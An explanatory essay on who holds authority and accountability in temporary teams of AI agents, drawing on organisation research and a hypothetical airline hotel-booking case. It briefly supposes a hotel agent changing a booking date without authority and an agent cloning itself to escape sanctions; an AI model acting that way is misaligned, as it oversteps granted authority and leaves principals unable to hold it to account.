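# Authority and accountability in temporary teams of AI agents

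## Temporary teams of AI agents, and what authority and accountability mean in them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over several steps. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a company's database or a payment service. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Many jobs need more access or more specialised skill than one agent has, so developers let agents bring in other agents. A temporary team is a group of agents that forms for one task and disbands when the task ends.

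Often one member, the lead agent, divides the task and assigns the parts to the others. It may pick them at run time, in which case no person has chosen the members beforehand. Delegation means handing another agent a task together with some authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that this involves more than dividing a task, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of accountability for the result. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the allocation of authority in long agent workflows is often far less explicit than the outcome the user asked for, and that connecting agents to one another does not establish who is responsible for a subtask.

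### How a team forms and ends

*Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a working example from Claude Code, the programming tool of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The user's main session acts as the lead. It starts other Claude sessions as "teammates", gives each a name and written instructions, and puts tasks on a shared list. Teammates can also pick tasks from the list themselves. A teammate does not see the lead's earlier conversation with the user, so if the instructions omit a detail or get it wrong, the teammate has no obvious other source for it. The feature is experimental and off by default. Once a user turns it on, the lead may form a team without the user's request or confirmation. By contrast, OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, starts a new agent only when the user explicitly asks for one, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

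The lead can send a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept, or reject with an explanation. When the session closes, the software deletes the file that lists the team's members but keeps the task list on the user's machine for a time. Users can resume the session, but this does not restore teammates that ran inside it, and Anthropic warns that the lead may still try to message them.

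All members of a Claude Code team run on one company's software and work for one user. Agents from different companies need a common protocol. The best supported is A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how one agent recruits another under this protocol. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. The task moves through a series of states until it is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, after which it accepts no more messages. The recruiting side has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or internal plan.

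When a team dissolves, its agents stop or leave, and its permissions should lapse. A recruited agent that leaves may go on working for its own company and serve other customers the same day, while a lead agent that existed only for the task is gone once it stops.

### The hotel-booking case

The following case is invented, but its agents resemble those in the A2A Project's *What is A2A*, which uses a trip with separate flight and hotel agents to explain why the protocol exists.

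An airline cancels an evening flight and needs hotel rooms for its passengers. Its lead agent recruits a hotel agent that another company built and runs, a bank's payment agent, and a checking agent to review the booking. The lead agent puts the wrong date in its request. The hotel agent finds rooms for that date, the checking agent raises no objection, and the payment agent pays for 120 non-refundable rooms at €150 each, €18,000 in all. At 20:00 the team dissolves. The lead and checking agents shut down, and the other two return to their companies' ordinary work. At 23:00 the passengers reach the hotels, which have no rooms for them that night.

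No single step in this sequence looks like a malfunction. If the companies used A2A, the hotel agent's task ended as "completed", which was accurate because the agent did what the request asked. Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger with a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without examining them. They argue that current agents comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small mismatch passes unchallenged down a long chain of delegation. A valid date on a hotel request does not trigger one. Their argument is an analogy with human organisations, not an experimental finding, but it is enough to explain the hotel case. They also want tighter limits on irreversible actions, which would include a non-refundable payment.

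### Authority, and the ability to act

Authority is the right to decide or act. It differs from technical ability, which is what the software lets an agent do. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early working draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu hold that an automated system can exercise only the authority a principal has granted it. People who hold a key to a room usually understand that the key does not give them the right to enter at any hour. Software needs explicit controls to impose such restrictions. Without them, Bucci and Lu write, agents act "to the limits of what they can do".

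The airline's lead agent could request rooms for any night, but the airline had authorized it to house stranded passengers only on the night of the cancellation. A technical permission that reads "may book hotels up to a certain sum" covers any night, so the booking for the wrong night was within the permission but outside the airline's intent. Bucci and Lu regard this gap between what a principal means and what a credential expresses as a persistent problem. Now suppose the hotel agent had noticed the mismatch and changed the date without asking anyone. The passengers would have had rooms on the right night, but the agent would have exceeded its authority. Whether an agent had authority therefore can't be judged by whether the results were good or bad.

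A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that states its purpose, limits, duration and whether the holder may pass it on. If the holder may do so, then under the rule of attenuation it may pass on only part of its own authority.

Authority is usually divided into decision rights, each covering one kind of decision: to propose, approve, carry out, check or stop something. The right to check does not include the right to stop, so a checking agent that may only file a comment can find a wrong date and still be unable to hold the payment. Bucci and Lu define authority more narrowly, saying that an agent exercises it only when it commits resources or changes something, not when it merely recommends. Their distinction is useful for deciding which actions to lock, but it understates how much a request can settle. In the hotel case, the decisive act was writing a date, hours before anyone arrived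 and before any money moved.

A decision right can also exist without anyone using it. A Claude Code teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it changes anything, but the software approves the plan in the lead's name as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks, which are a separate safeguard. However, someone who saw only the word "approved" in the log would think the lead had judged the plan.

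### Two senses of responsibility

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) finds two meanings of "responsible" throughout the literature. Assigned responsibility is the duty, fixed before the work starts, to see that a given task is done properly. The checking agent had such a duty for the booking. Responsibility for an outcome is the part an agent or person had in bringing it about, judged afterwards. In this case it lies primarily with the lead agent, which wrote the wrong date. The hotel and checking agents share it because either could have caught the mistake. The payment agent shares it because its transfer turned a mistaken request into a loss, even if nobody had given it any duty concerning dates. Whether an agent that had a part in the outcome deserves blame also depends on what it knew and was able to do.

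### Accountability

In everyday speech, "accountability" can mean almost any form of good conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a narrower definition for the study of European government that carries over well to other settings. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, and it need not be the actor's principal.

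Scholars disagree about the last element, and some would accept reporting and debate as enough. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, even if no one imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include informal ones, such as a ruined reputation, and cases in which the forum exposes a fault and another body acts on it.

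The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability, including transparency and control. Publishing every message its agents exchanged would make the airline transparent, but there would be accountability only once a particular forum examined the messages and could act on them. A spending cap set before the task is a form of control, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the conduct in question, although an actor that expects to answer for its conduct may behave better beforehand.

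By this list, the lead agent's accountability changes within an evening. At 19:30 a duty manager at the airline could have asked it which night it had booked and why, judged the answer wrong and withdrawn its right to spend. At 23:30 she has at best a decision record, a stored account of who decided what, under which authority, on what information and when. She can judge the conduct it describes, but the lead agent is no longer there to explain itself, answer her questions or face the consequences, so she has to turn to the companies behind the agents.

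Authority, responsibility and accountability are easy to confuse because the same person often has all three. Business managers combine accountability and authority on purpose. In a RACI chart, a common table for dividing up work, several people may be "responsible" for an activity, but only one is "accountable", and that person has the power to say yes or no. The hotel case shows how the three can be separated. Suppose the duty manager may cancel any booking but has no duty to watch this team and hears nothing until 23:00. She has authority, but no assigned responsibility and no part in the outcome. A checking agent with orders to prevent wrong bookings but no right to hold a payment has an assigned responsibility without the authority to meet it. If it had reported the wrong date to a lead agent that ignored the report, it would have done its duty and had no part in the loss.

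Responsibility for an outcome can exist without the other elements. Cranefield and Oren cite an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger does not take the empty seat between two strangers, who then meet and later marry. The passenger had a part in the marriage but had no authority over it or duty towards it, and nobody will ever ask the passenger to account for it. Accountability can also exist without the other elements. The hotel agent's company may have to explain its conduct to the airline, with its contract at risk, and the inquiry may then find that it had no part in the error. If instead its agent had changed the date unasked, the company would have to answer for the change because it had no authority to make it.

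### How agent teams differ from human ones

Film crews and emergency teams also assemble for one job and then break up, and permanent organisations lose track of their decisions too. Bovens describes officials who leave before it becomes obvious that their rules worked badly, and speaks of "orphaned decisions". But a departed official still exists, so a committee can summon her, and she has a name and a career to protect.

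The members of an agent team may not exist after the task ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents that create sub-agents for part of a job, which often disappear once that part is complete. The paper contrasts this with company law, under which a corporation must register a subsidiary and the subsidiary has its own directors. An agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts. Stopped agents can sometimes be restored. For example, Claude Code can bring back a stopped teammate with its saved conversation while the session is still running. The airline could try something similar by giving the lead agent's logs to a new copy of the same model and asking for an explanation, but the new copy would be reconstructing the reasons for a decision it had not made.

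Copying also lets an agent escape a judgement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that human accountability relies on "identity friction", the difficulty of becoming somebody else. An agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed firm open a "phoenix company" to escape its debts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two remedies and argues that the law will need both. A "thin" identity ties an agent's acts to the humans behind it. A "thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with stable, coherent goals, to which the law could attribute those acts directly. The thin kind looks far more attainable for an agent that existed for a single evening, because its goals had little time to prove stable.

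Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful that software agents can take part in accountability themselves. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a supply robot arrives hours late after meeting an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator questions it and learns that a rule allowed it to request a new mapping flight only if the map was at least a day old. Its map was two hours old, so the operator lowers the threshold to one hour. The consequence is a better rule, with no punishment. The new rule is useful because the same robots go out again the next day. In the hotel case, only the airline can pass the lesson on, because the lead agent that would need it does not exist yet.

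Agents in a team may also share one underlying model, which has no real equivalent among human colleagues. Claude Code teammates run on the lead's model by default. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents with a common model, prompt or source of information may make the same errors, so that a checking agent misses the first agent's mistakes and their agreement gives a false impression of reliability. This could be why the hotel and checking agents stayed silent. The airline would have trouble finding out, because A2A keeps the hotel agent's model hidden.

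Finally, an agent owns nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that it has no body to confine and no fear or shame, so most of the consequences that courts and employers use on people don't work on it. Who pays for the rooms therefore depends on the companies and their contracts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes giving agents something to lose by reviving the *peculium*, a fund in Roman law that capped an owner's liability at the fund's value. In the modern version, an agent must have registered capital or insurance before it may act. Such a fund could cover €18,000 for the airline, if someone can still establish which agent the fund belonged to.

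## How ad hoc human teams assign authority

Film crews, trauma teams and firefighters often work with people they have never met, yet they usually know within minutes who may decide what. Organisation researchers have studied how they do this since the 1970s, mostly by watching and interviewing them at work. Their findings are an obvious starting point for running agent teams, whose members have even less time to get to know each other. But every arrangement in these studies relies on something outside the team, such as shared training, a career or a permanent employer, and an agent may have none of these.

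### Temporary organisations and film crews

Goodman and Goodman (1976), who studied theatre productions, described a temporary system as a group of people with different skills who work together on a complex task for a limited time. Lundin and Söderholm (1995) built a general theory of temporary organisations on four concepts: time, task, team and transition. "Transition" is the change the organisation exists to bring about, after which it has no reason to continue. In a permanent firm, authority can develop gradually as colleagues learn whose judgement to rely on. Members of a theatre production have to be ready by opening night, so they must arrive mostly knowing who decides what.

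In *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, Bechky (2006) studied film projects and argued that temporary organisations are much more stable than they look, because a well-understood system of roles carries over from one project to the next. On any set, the gaffer is in charge of lighting, and the grips handle the rigging that supports lights and cameras. A gaffer who joins a crew of strangers knows which decisions are hers and whom to ask about the rest, and her new colleagues know this too.

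The roles leave many details open, and crews settle these as they work. Bechky observed crews doing this through enthusiastic thanking, polite admonishing, and joking about roles. For instance, a grip who moves a lamp without asking might hear a joke about having joined the lighting department and learn the limits of the role without a quarrel.

Bechky gives two reasons why roles hold on a film set. The first is that crew members build their careers by moving from one production to the next. They have learned their roles on earlier sets and can expect to meet again, and a bad impression can follow them to the next job. The second is that the set is a "temporary total institution", which takes over its members' lives for the length of the shoot and lets them see each other's work, so they notice when someone oversteps.

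### Trust before acquaintance

A role tells strangers who is entitled to decide, but they may still doubt whether that person will decide well. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) draws on Goodman and Goodman's work to explain why this doubt doesn't stop temporary groups from working. Members have no time to build trust from experience, so they base it on roles instead. They trust an engineer because she is an engineer and people in that role behave predictably. They also act as if trust already existed, which can create it. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (Robert and colleagues, 2009) argues that this trust forms before people interact and is a separate kind from the trust that grows out of working together, not an early stage of it.

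Later researchers disagreed about where swift trust comes from. *How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) collected seven possible bases from the literature, including clear roles, professional qualifications, reputation and the prospect of working together again, and tested them in a survey of 172 project managers. Bases related to team composition had the strongest effects. Reputation and institutional information had much weaker effects, and members' active efforts to create trust were largely irrelevant. That last result counts against the idea that swift trust is a self-fulfilling prophecy. However, a survey of managers measures their perceptions of trust, which may differ from what made their teams work.

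Swift trust makes people willing to accept the authority of a role before they have seen how its holder uses it. The authority itself comes from the role. Accepting it this early is reasonable only if the role means much the same to everyone and someone outside the group has checked that its holder is competent, as a medical school does for a doctor.

### Incident command

A large emergency brings together whole organisations, each with its own ranks and habits. Many public safety agencies use the incident command system, a standard template for a temporary organisation. An incident commander leads sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each agency can fit its people into these sections. According to *Perspectives on Preparedness* (2001), the commander in this type of system, or a joint command team from several agencies, is responsible for resolving the emergency and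 delegates authority to the participants along a clear chain.

The first qualified officer on the scene normally takes command. A more senior officer who arrives later takes over only through an explicit transfer, in which the outgoing commander briefs the successor and the two make sure that everyone at the scene knows about the change. This way, people can always tell whose orders to follow.

Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used the incident command system and found that a strict hierarchy could be flexible. Authority over a problem could move to whoever had the expertise for it, regardless of rank, while the formal chain of command stayed in place. For example, if a warehouse fire turns out to involve leaking chemicals, a junior firefighter with the right training may direct the crew at the tank while the incident commander remains in charge of the whole operation.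 This is a smaller change than a transfer of command because it covers one kind of decision and ends when the problem is resolved.

Both shifts in authority depend on preparation. The agencies have to adopt the same template and train in it before the emergency, so that "operations" or "command" means the same thing to a police officer and a firefighter. Someone at the scene also has to know who has which expertise, or authority can't move to, for example, the person who understands chemicals.

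### Trauma teams

In a trauma team, the lead role passes back and forth between members. *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) studied the resuscitation unit of an American trauma centre that admits more than 7,000 patients a year. Klein spent ten months on the project, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In the first phase, the researchers interviewed ten staff members, asking open questions such as who the leader was, and spent more than 150 hours observing the treatment of about 100 patients.

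A team forms when a patient arrives and usually lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. It typically consists of an attending surgeon (the most experienced member), a surgical fellow (in an extra year of training), three to six residents (less experienced doctors), an anaesthetist, a nurse and a technician. Some residents joined the unit only days earlier and will leave at the end of the month. Because shifts differ in length, the team for the next patient may have different members.

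Klein and colleagues observed senior leaders quickly and repeatedly handing the active lead to junior ones and taking it back as the demands of the task changed, a pattern they call "dynamic delegation". The senior surgeon keeps her authority when she hands over the lead, because she can take it back at any time without having to show that the junior doctor broke a rule. They also call this leadership "deindividualized", meaning that it belongs to positions in the hierarchy and not to particular people, so a fellow on his first shift with an attending surgeon already knows that she can take back the lead.

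The centre has to give patients reliable care, and it also trains more than 250 residents and fellows a year. Klein and colleagues conclude that the practice helps with both, but their study was qualitative and covered a single, highly regarded centre, with no comparison unit. The practice also required a senior person in the room who could follow the patient's condition and take over the work herself, which a supervisor who sees only a report afterwards cannot do in time.

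### When clear roles are not enough

*Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) describes an emergency department whose staff had well-defined roles but coordinated badly. Nurses, residents and attending doctors each took a patient's chart from a counter, did their part and put the chart back for the next available person. Any nurse could work with any doctor, which was supposed to avoid idle time. A doctor might share six patients with six different nurses, and staff later recalled not knowing who their partners were or where to find them.

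The hospital then divided the department into four "pods". Each had its own beds, computers and supplies, and a staff of one attending doctor, one or two residents and usually three nurses. Patients went to the pods in rotation, and everyone in a pod was responsible for all of its patients. The hospital assigned staff to pods more or less at random for each shift. A pod's staff could change entirely within five hours, and the researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after working side by side for an hour.

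Valentine and Edmondson use the term "team scaffold" for a structure that stays the same while the team's members keep changing. It has a boundary that shows who is on the team, a small set of roles that anyone with the right training can fill, and shared responsibility for a whole task.

In the pods, residents still ordered tests and decided on treatment, nurses carried out the orders, and attending doctors approved or changed them. But colleagues could now ask each other for an explanation and expect to get one. A nurse told the researchers that if her pod was running badly, she could ask where her doctor was, and he would be accountable to her. In Bovens's terms, the members of a pod became a forum for one another, though usually with no consequences beyond irritation. This did not always work. One attending doctor repeatedly asked a nurse for laboratory tests and was still waiting two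 hours later.

Valentine and Edmondson measured the effect using about 18 months of electronic patient records, covering 620 staff members. The average time patients spent in the department fell from 8.3 hours to 5.3. After adjusting for earlier trends, extra staffing and the training period, they estimated the improvement at three hours, or nearly 40%. The average number of colleagues with whom a person shared patients in a day dropped from 17.1 to 12.8, which statistically accounted for 38% of the effect. Deaths in the department did not increase, and the available measures of quality showed no significant change.

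These figures come from one department that had unusual room for improvement, because its earlier performance was so poor that a national comparison group treated it as an outlier. The redesign team also standardised procedures and added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the pods. The pods also led staff to compete in what they called the "Pod Wars", and some nurses reported that pods rarely helped each other. The scaffold needed a permanent hospital to draw the boundaries, train the staff and distribute the patients.

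### Software that assembles teams of strangers

Two projects led from Stanford University studied how much of this structure software could provide for freelancers with no common workplace. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz et al., 2014) describes a platform called Foundry, which represents a project as a chain of tasks. Each task has a description, a planned length, an input and an output that goes to the next task. Each also has a "directly responsible individual", a worker who has authority only for the duration of the task, coordinates the others on it and makes sure that it is finished on time and to a good standard.

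The researchers then ran an experiment with six teams made up of 22 freelancers from the online marketplace oDesk. Every team had to turn a sketch into a working web application for planning parties. Three "flash teams" followed a sequence of tasks the researchers had laid out in Foundry. The other three had the same chat and file-sharing tools but organised themselves.

All six teams finished the job to an acceptable standard. The flash teams needed an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes of paid work, and the self-managed teams needed 23 hours and 47 minutes. Every flash team used less working time than any self-managed team. The difference was statistically significant at p = 0.05, the lowest value this one-tailed test can produce with three teams on each side, because there are only 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. The difference in elapsed time is less clear. A self-managed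 team finished first, after 12 hours and 24 minutes, but it had the highest cost of the six.

The experiment tested planned tasks, automatic notices and named responsibility together, so it can't show how much the directly responsible individuals contributed. It also had no team with a human project manager, a comparison Retelny and colleagues consider important.

A more serious weakness of flash teams was that they kept failing when the researchers tried them on open-ended projects, because nobody could list all the tasks in advance. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed chain of tasks with a hierarchy that its members could change. The leader at the top holds all decision rights and may delegate some of them to team leads. When a worker submits a finished task, the person one level up accepts it or sends it back. Any member can also copy the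 current structure, edit the roles, teams or tasks in the copy, and submit the result as a proposal to the person one level up, who decides whether to approve it.

Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks and a budget for a project: an application for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game and a website for planning company workshops. They brought in 93 freelancers, who worked in 24 teams. The software took 14 minutes on average to find someone for a role. All three organisations completed their projects, and independent reviewers found the results acceptable. Authority changed hands during the work. When the lead of one programming team struggled to make a plan, the project leader kept him on as a programmer and put a colleague in charge.

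The three organisations made 566 changes to their own structure, and team leads proposed 68% of them. Valentine and colleagues write that ordinary members proposed 22% and the leaders 9%, but their breakdown by organisation implies that these two figures are swapped. If the breakdown is right, ordinary members made little use of their right to propose changes, and they proposed none in the ambulance project, which made the most changes.

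The project was meant to show that such organisations are possible, not that they are better than others, and it had no comparison group. The organisations also depended on freelancers whose skills had already been checked. To join the pool for a type of work, freelancers completed a test task of one to three hours, which an expert reviewed. Foundry supplied the chain of authority but not the workers' professional skills, and a human leader headed each organisation.

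### Whether the models carry over to AI agents

The argument for applying these models to agents has three premises: roles known in advance let strangers coordinate, developers can give agents roles, and a written role does for an agent what training and a career do for a person. If all three are true, a good set of role descriptions should be enough to settle who decides in a temporary team of agents.

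The studies support the first premise, with one correction. In the emergency department, clear roles worked much better once people also knew which colleagues shared their task and that all of them were responsible for all of it. The second premise is easy to accept, because written instructions can assign a role and a company can tie permissions to it. For example, a company can deny a checking agent access to payments.

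The argument therefore depends on the third premise. The table lists what each human model relies on besides the role, and what the hotel-booking team has instead.

| Human model | What it relies on | The hotel-booking team |
|---|---|---|
| Film crew roles | Careers that continue on the next set, and work that colleagues can see | The lead agent has no next job, and the hotel agent's inner workings are hidden from it |
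| Swift trust | Outside proof of competence, such as a medical degree | Each company describes its own agent |
| Incident command | Agencies that have trained in the same system | The companies may share a message format, but they have never practised together |
| Dynamic delegation | A senior doctor at the bedside who can take over | The duty manager hears nothing until 23:00 |
| Team scaffolds | A hospital that sets boundaries and assigns shared work | No organisation stands above the airline, the hotel agent's company and the bank |
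| Flash teams and organisations | Tested professionals, and a person who plans or approves the work | The lead agent divides the work and picks the members itself |

One objection to the third premise is that a person's role title reflects years of practice, whereas the label "checker" gives an agent no experience that its underlying model lacks. The surgical fellow in a trauma team has been through medical school and a residency, which is why the attending surgeon can hand over the lead in seconds. An experienced clerk on an airline's night desk, asked to check hotel rooms for stranded passengers, would probably compare the date with the cancelled flight's even if her instructions never mentioned dates, because she knows what the rooms are for. The checking agent had the same kind of assignment and raised no objection.

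Another objection is that even human teams coordinate only partly through written roles. *Latitude or Latent Control* (Bechky and Chung, 2018) compared four film projects with a manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. It found that in both settings, occupational communities, groups of workers who share a craft and its standards, controlled much of the coordination. The film studios openly gave them this control. At the manufacturer, the engineers, technicians and assemblers visibly followed the company's procedures but quietly coordinated by the norms of their own occupations. Copying that company's written procedures would therefore have missed part of what made them work. An agent's role description is a written procedure of this kind, but the agent has no occupational community to supply what the description leaves out.

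The remaining objection is that the lead agent in the hotel case may lack a gaffer's motive for restraint. A gaffer who keeps overruling her colleagues may find it harder to get her next job, and she knows this while she is working. The lead agent stops existing at 20:00. Its company may have a reputation to lose, but that affects the agent's conduct only if the company has designed the agent to take it into account.

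The freelancers in the flash experiments had no shared history and no permanent organisation around them, and some left when their task was done. Software set out who was responsible for what and who could approve it, and this was enough for them to produce working applications. With agents, software can also enforce these limits. A payment system can refuse any transfer that an agent's role does not allow, whereas a doctor's training only discourages her from exceeding her role. Language models are trained on large amounts of professional writing, so a role description may draw out some of what a person gains in training. The survey by Kroeger and colleagues suggests that reputation matters less in temporary teams than the film studies imply.

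This reply is convincing about the division of authority. Software can record that one agent proposes, another approves and a third may stop the work, and it can enforce these limits more strictly than a film crew could. The flash experiments do not show the same for judgement, because the workers were strangers to each other but already trained. The freelancers in the 2014 experiment had an average customer rating of 4.66 out of 5. In the ambulance project, the leader could not find an expert in American medical privacy law, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to study it and put the engineer in touch with a compliance officer. The engineer knew enough about his own field to learn what the role required. The survey is also of limited help, because it measured what makes managers trust a new team, and people who trust each other quickly may still make poor decisions.

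Permissions also can't make an agent notice a problem inside its role, even though they can prevent it from acting outside that role. No agent in the hotel case made a decision that belonged to another, but they still failed because all of them accepted a wrong date from an agent that was entitled to send it.

For the same reason, swift trust is a doubtful model for agents. The difficulty with human strangers is getting them to rely on each other before they have evidence. If current agents are as compliant as Tomašev and colleagues argue, they need less encouragement to trust and more willingness to question each other, as a trained nurse does when she asks a doctor whether he meant to prescribe a certain dose.

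The third premise therefore holds for the part of a role that sets out who may decide, but is unproven for the part that makes someone decide well. Until experiments on agent teams show how much a role description changes an agent's behaviour, a company that borrows a human model has to replace each of its missing supports. The airline could test a checking agent on bookings with deliberate errors before recruiting it, much as the flash organisations tested freelancers before admitting them to the pool. It could require every request to name the cancelled flight and the purpose of the rooms, so that the other agents can check the date against them. It could also notify the duty manager before the bank pays, while she can still take back the lead.

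## Ways to divide decision rights among agents

Before a company can give agents roles, it has to work out which part of each decision belongs to which role. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps: making a proposal (initiation), choosing whether it goes ahead (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved (monitoring). These steps roughly match the rights to propose, approve, carry out and check, but the right to stop a decision already under way has no step of its own.

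Fama and Jensen argue that large corporations survive, although their managers risk other people's money, because one group proposes and carries out projects while another approves and monitors them. A manager may propose one project and approve somebody else's, but should not have sole control of any project from start to finish.

In small firms, one or two people often have all the knowledge a decision needs, and that knowledge is hard to pass on. These firms usually let the same people do all four steps, and limit the danger by making them the owners, who bear the losses. An AI agent can't bear losses. The airline pays for the empty rooms, so by this reasoning the lead agent should not both request a booking and approve it. Fama and Jensen were worried about self-interested managers, and the lead agent only got a date wrong, but a separate approver can also catch mistakes if it has the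 information to recognise them.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a specialist's choice. But if the specialist knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does best to approve the specialist's proposal, because any alternative the superior picked would probably be worse. The specialist then has real authority without formal authority.

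In their model, the superior learns what each possible project is worth with probability p, and the specialist does so with probability s. Her best project is worth B to her, and the specialist's favourite is worth a fraction a of that on average. If she is informed, she picks her own best project. If only the specialist is informed, she approves the specialist's favourite. If neither is, they do nothing, because some projects are harmful. Before the cost of her own research, she can therefore expect

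pB + (1 − p)saB.

Suppose p is 0.2, s is 0.9 and a is 0.8. The specialist then effectively decides in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the superior could have refused every time. The benefit of raising p is proportional to (1 − sa)B, which is 0.28B here but would be 0.6B if the specialist were informed only half the time. A better-informed specialist therefore gives the superior less reason to check.

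A lead agent that approves whatever hotel the hotel agent proposes has only formal authority over the choice. The hotel agent effectively picks the hotel, because it can see prices and vacancies. To gain real authority, the lead agent would need its own information, such as prices from a second source. The lead agent did have real authority over the date, because only it had the flight details, although the others could have refused its request.

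Having too many subordinates or too little time also weakens a superior's control. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once they receive it. In their model, though, a firm gains from overloading its managers somewhat, because a specialist who expects no interference works harder to find good projects. This argument about effort is doubtful for AI agents, which may search equally hard whoever has the last word, but the argument about information doesn't depend on motivation.

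A superior can also let the specialist act without approval but keep the right to stop the project later, at some loss to herself. Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation". She will use the right only if she would lose more by letting the project continue. This would work for refundable hotel rooms. Cancelling a non-refundable room saves nothing, so she has to approve the booking before payment.

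### Command by a lead agent

Under the simplest scheme, the lead agent decides who does what and whether the results are good enough. It can overrule any member, and its principal can overrule it. There are no ties, because only one agent decides. If a member fails, the lead gives the work to another, but the scheme has no built-in way to handle a failure of the lead.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) refines this scheme by dividing the work into "task units", each with a responsible agent and a separate supervising agent. The responsible agent does the work and any revisions, while the supervising agent "retains accountability for its parent objective", the larger goal that the unit serves. If the hotel agent is responsible for finding 120 rooms, its supervisor still has to make sure that the passengers have somewhere to stay. This is closer to assigned responsibility than to accountability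 in Bovens's sense, because the supervisor has a duty to achieve the goal, not to justify its conduct to a forum.

The agent that delegates a unit also sets the criteria for accepting its result. When the responsible agent submits its work, a reviewer, normally the supervisor, assesses it. AutoSwarm accepts the result only if it meets the criteria and the reviewer approves, and units that depend on the result can't start until then. If a unit fails or is cancelled, other agents can't use its output as an accepted result. Review seems to matter, since removing it lowered the system's success rate on a planning test by about 13 percentage points.

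Under this rule, the "completed" status of the hotel agent's task would not have been enough to trigger the payment. But the lead agent would have written both the request and the acceptance criteria, so the wrong date would probably have appeared in both. AutoSwarm also allows a specialist reviewer, though the supervisor must still combine the results. The reviewer could catch the error if it took the date from the airline's flight records instead of the lead agent's request.

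If an agent misses a deadline or produces unusable work, AutoSwarm alerts the supervisor. The supervisor can ask for clarification, assign a replacement or change which results the next step requires. If none of these works, that branch of the task fails. Each problem goes up one level, so this method can't help when the top agent fails.

### When a supervisor is worth its cost

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses a mathematical model to work out how large a team should be and when it should have a supervisor. A designer cannot see how much effort each agent makes, only a noisy measure of the team's total output. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus for every unit of measured output. The agents are identical and dislike uncertain pay. The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², where n is the number of agents, σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement, and G grows more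 than proportionally with n. For a team of a given size, the best bonus is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²),

where q is the price of a unit of output, r is the agents' aversion to risk and c reflects the cost of their effort. A larger team is harder to measure, so its agents should get a smaller bonus.

If the designer can also choose the size of the team, the best response to more noise is to use fewer agents. The best bonus then changes less than it would in a team of fixed size. It doesn't change at all if G is a power function, G(n) = Anᵞ with γ greater than 1, and Ray proves that this is true only for power functions. The best bonus is then q(γ − 1)/γ. With γ = 2, it is always half the price q, and doubling σ² reduces the best team size by about 29%.

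A supervising agent can reduce the noise, but it uses resources and needs a bonus too. Ray finds that a supervisor is most useful when the output is valuable and the noise is moderate. When there is little noise, a simple automatic measure is enough, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much. In the power-function case, a supervisor is worth adding only if it justifies a considerably larger team, more than twice as large when γ = 2. The designer should also match the best supervisors with the best workers.

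Ray has not tested these theoretical results on real agents. The most doubtful assumption is that agents adjust their effort to their pay and dislike risk. Ray suggests that a low payoff could use up an agent's budget and shut it down. That could apply to an agent that pays for its own computing, but the airline's lead agent doesn't. The supervisor in Ray's model only measures and improves performance, so the model does not cover the right to refuse a booking. The model's most useful lesson for the airline is to consider a smaller team when it can't tell how well a larger one is doing.

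### Fixed roles

MOISE+ is a model for specifying a team's organisation in advance. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) illustrates it with a soccer team. A specification has three parts. The structural part lists the roles, how many agents may hold each one, and which roles have authority over others. The functional part breaks the team's goal into smaller goals and groups these into "missions". The deontic part states which missions each role must or may take on, and when.

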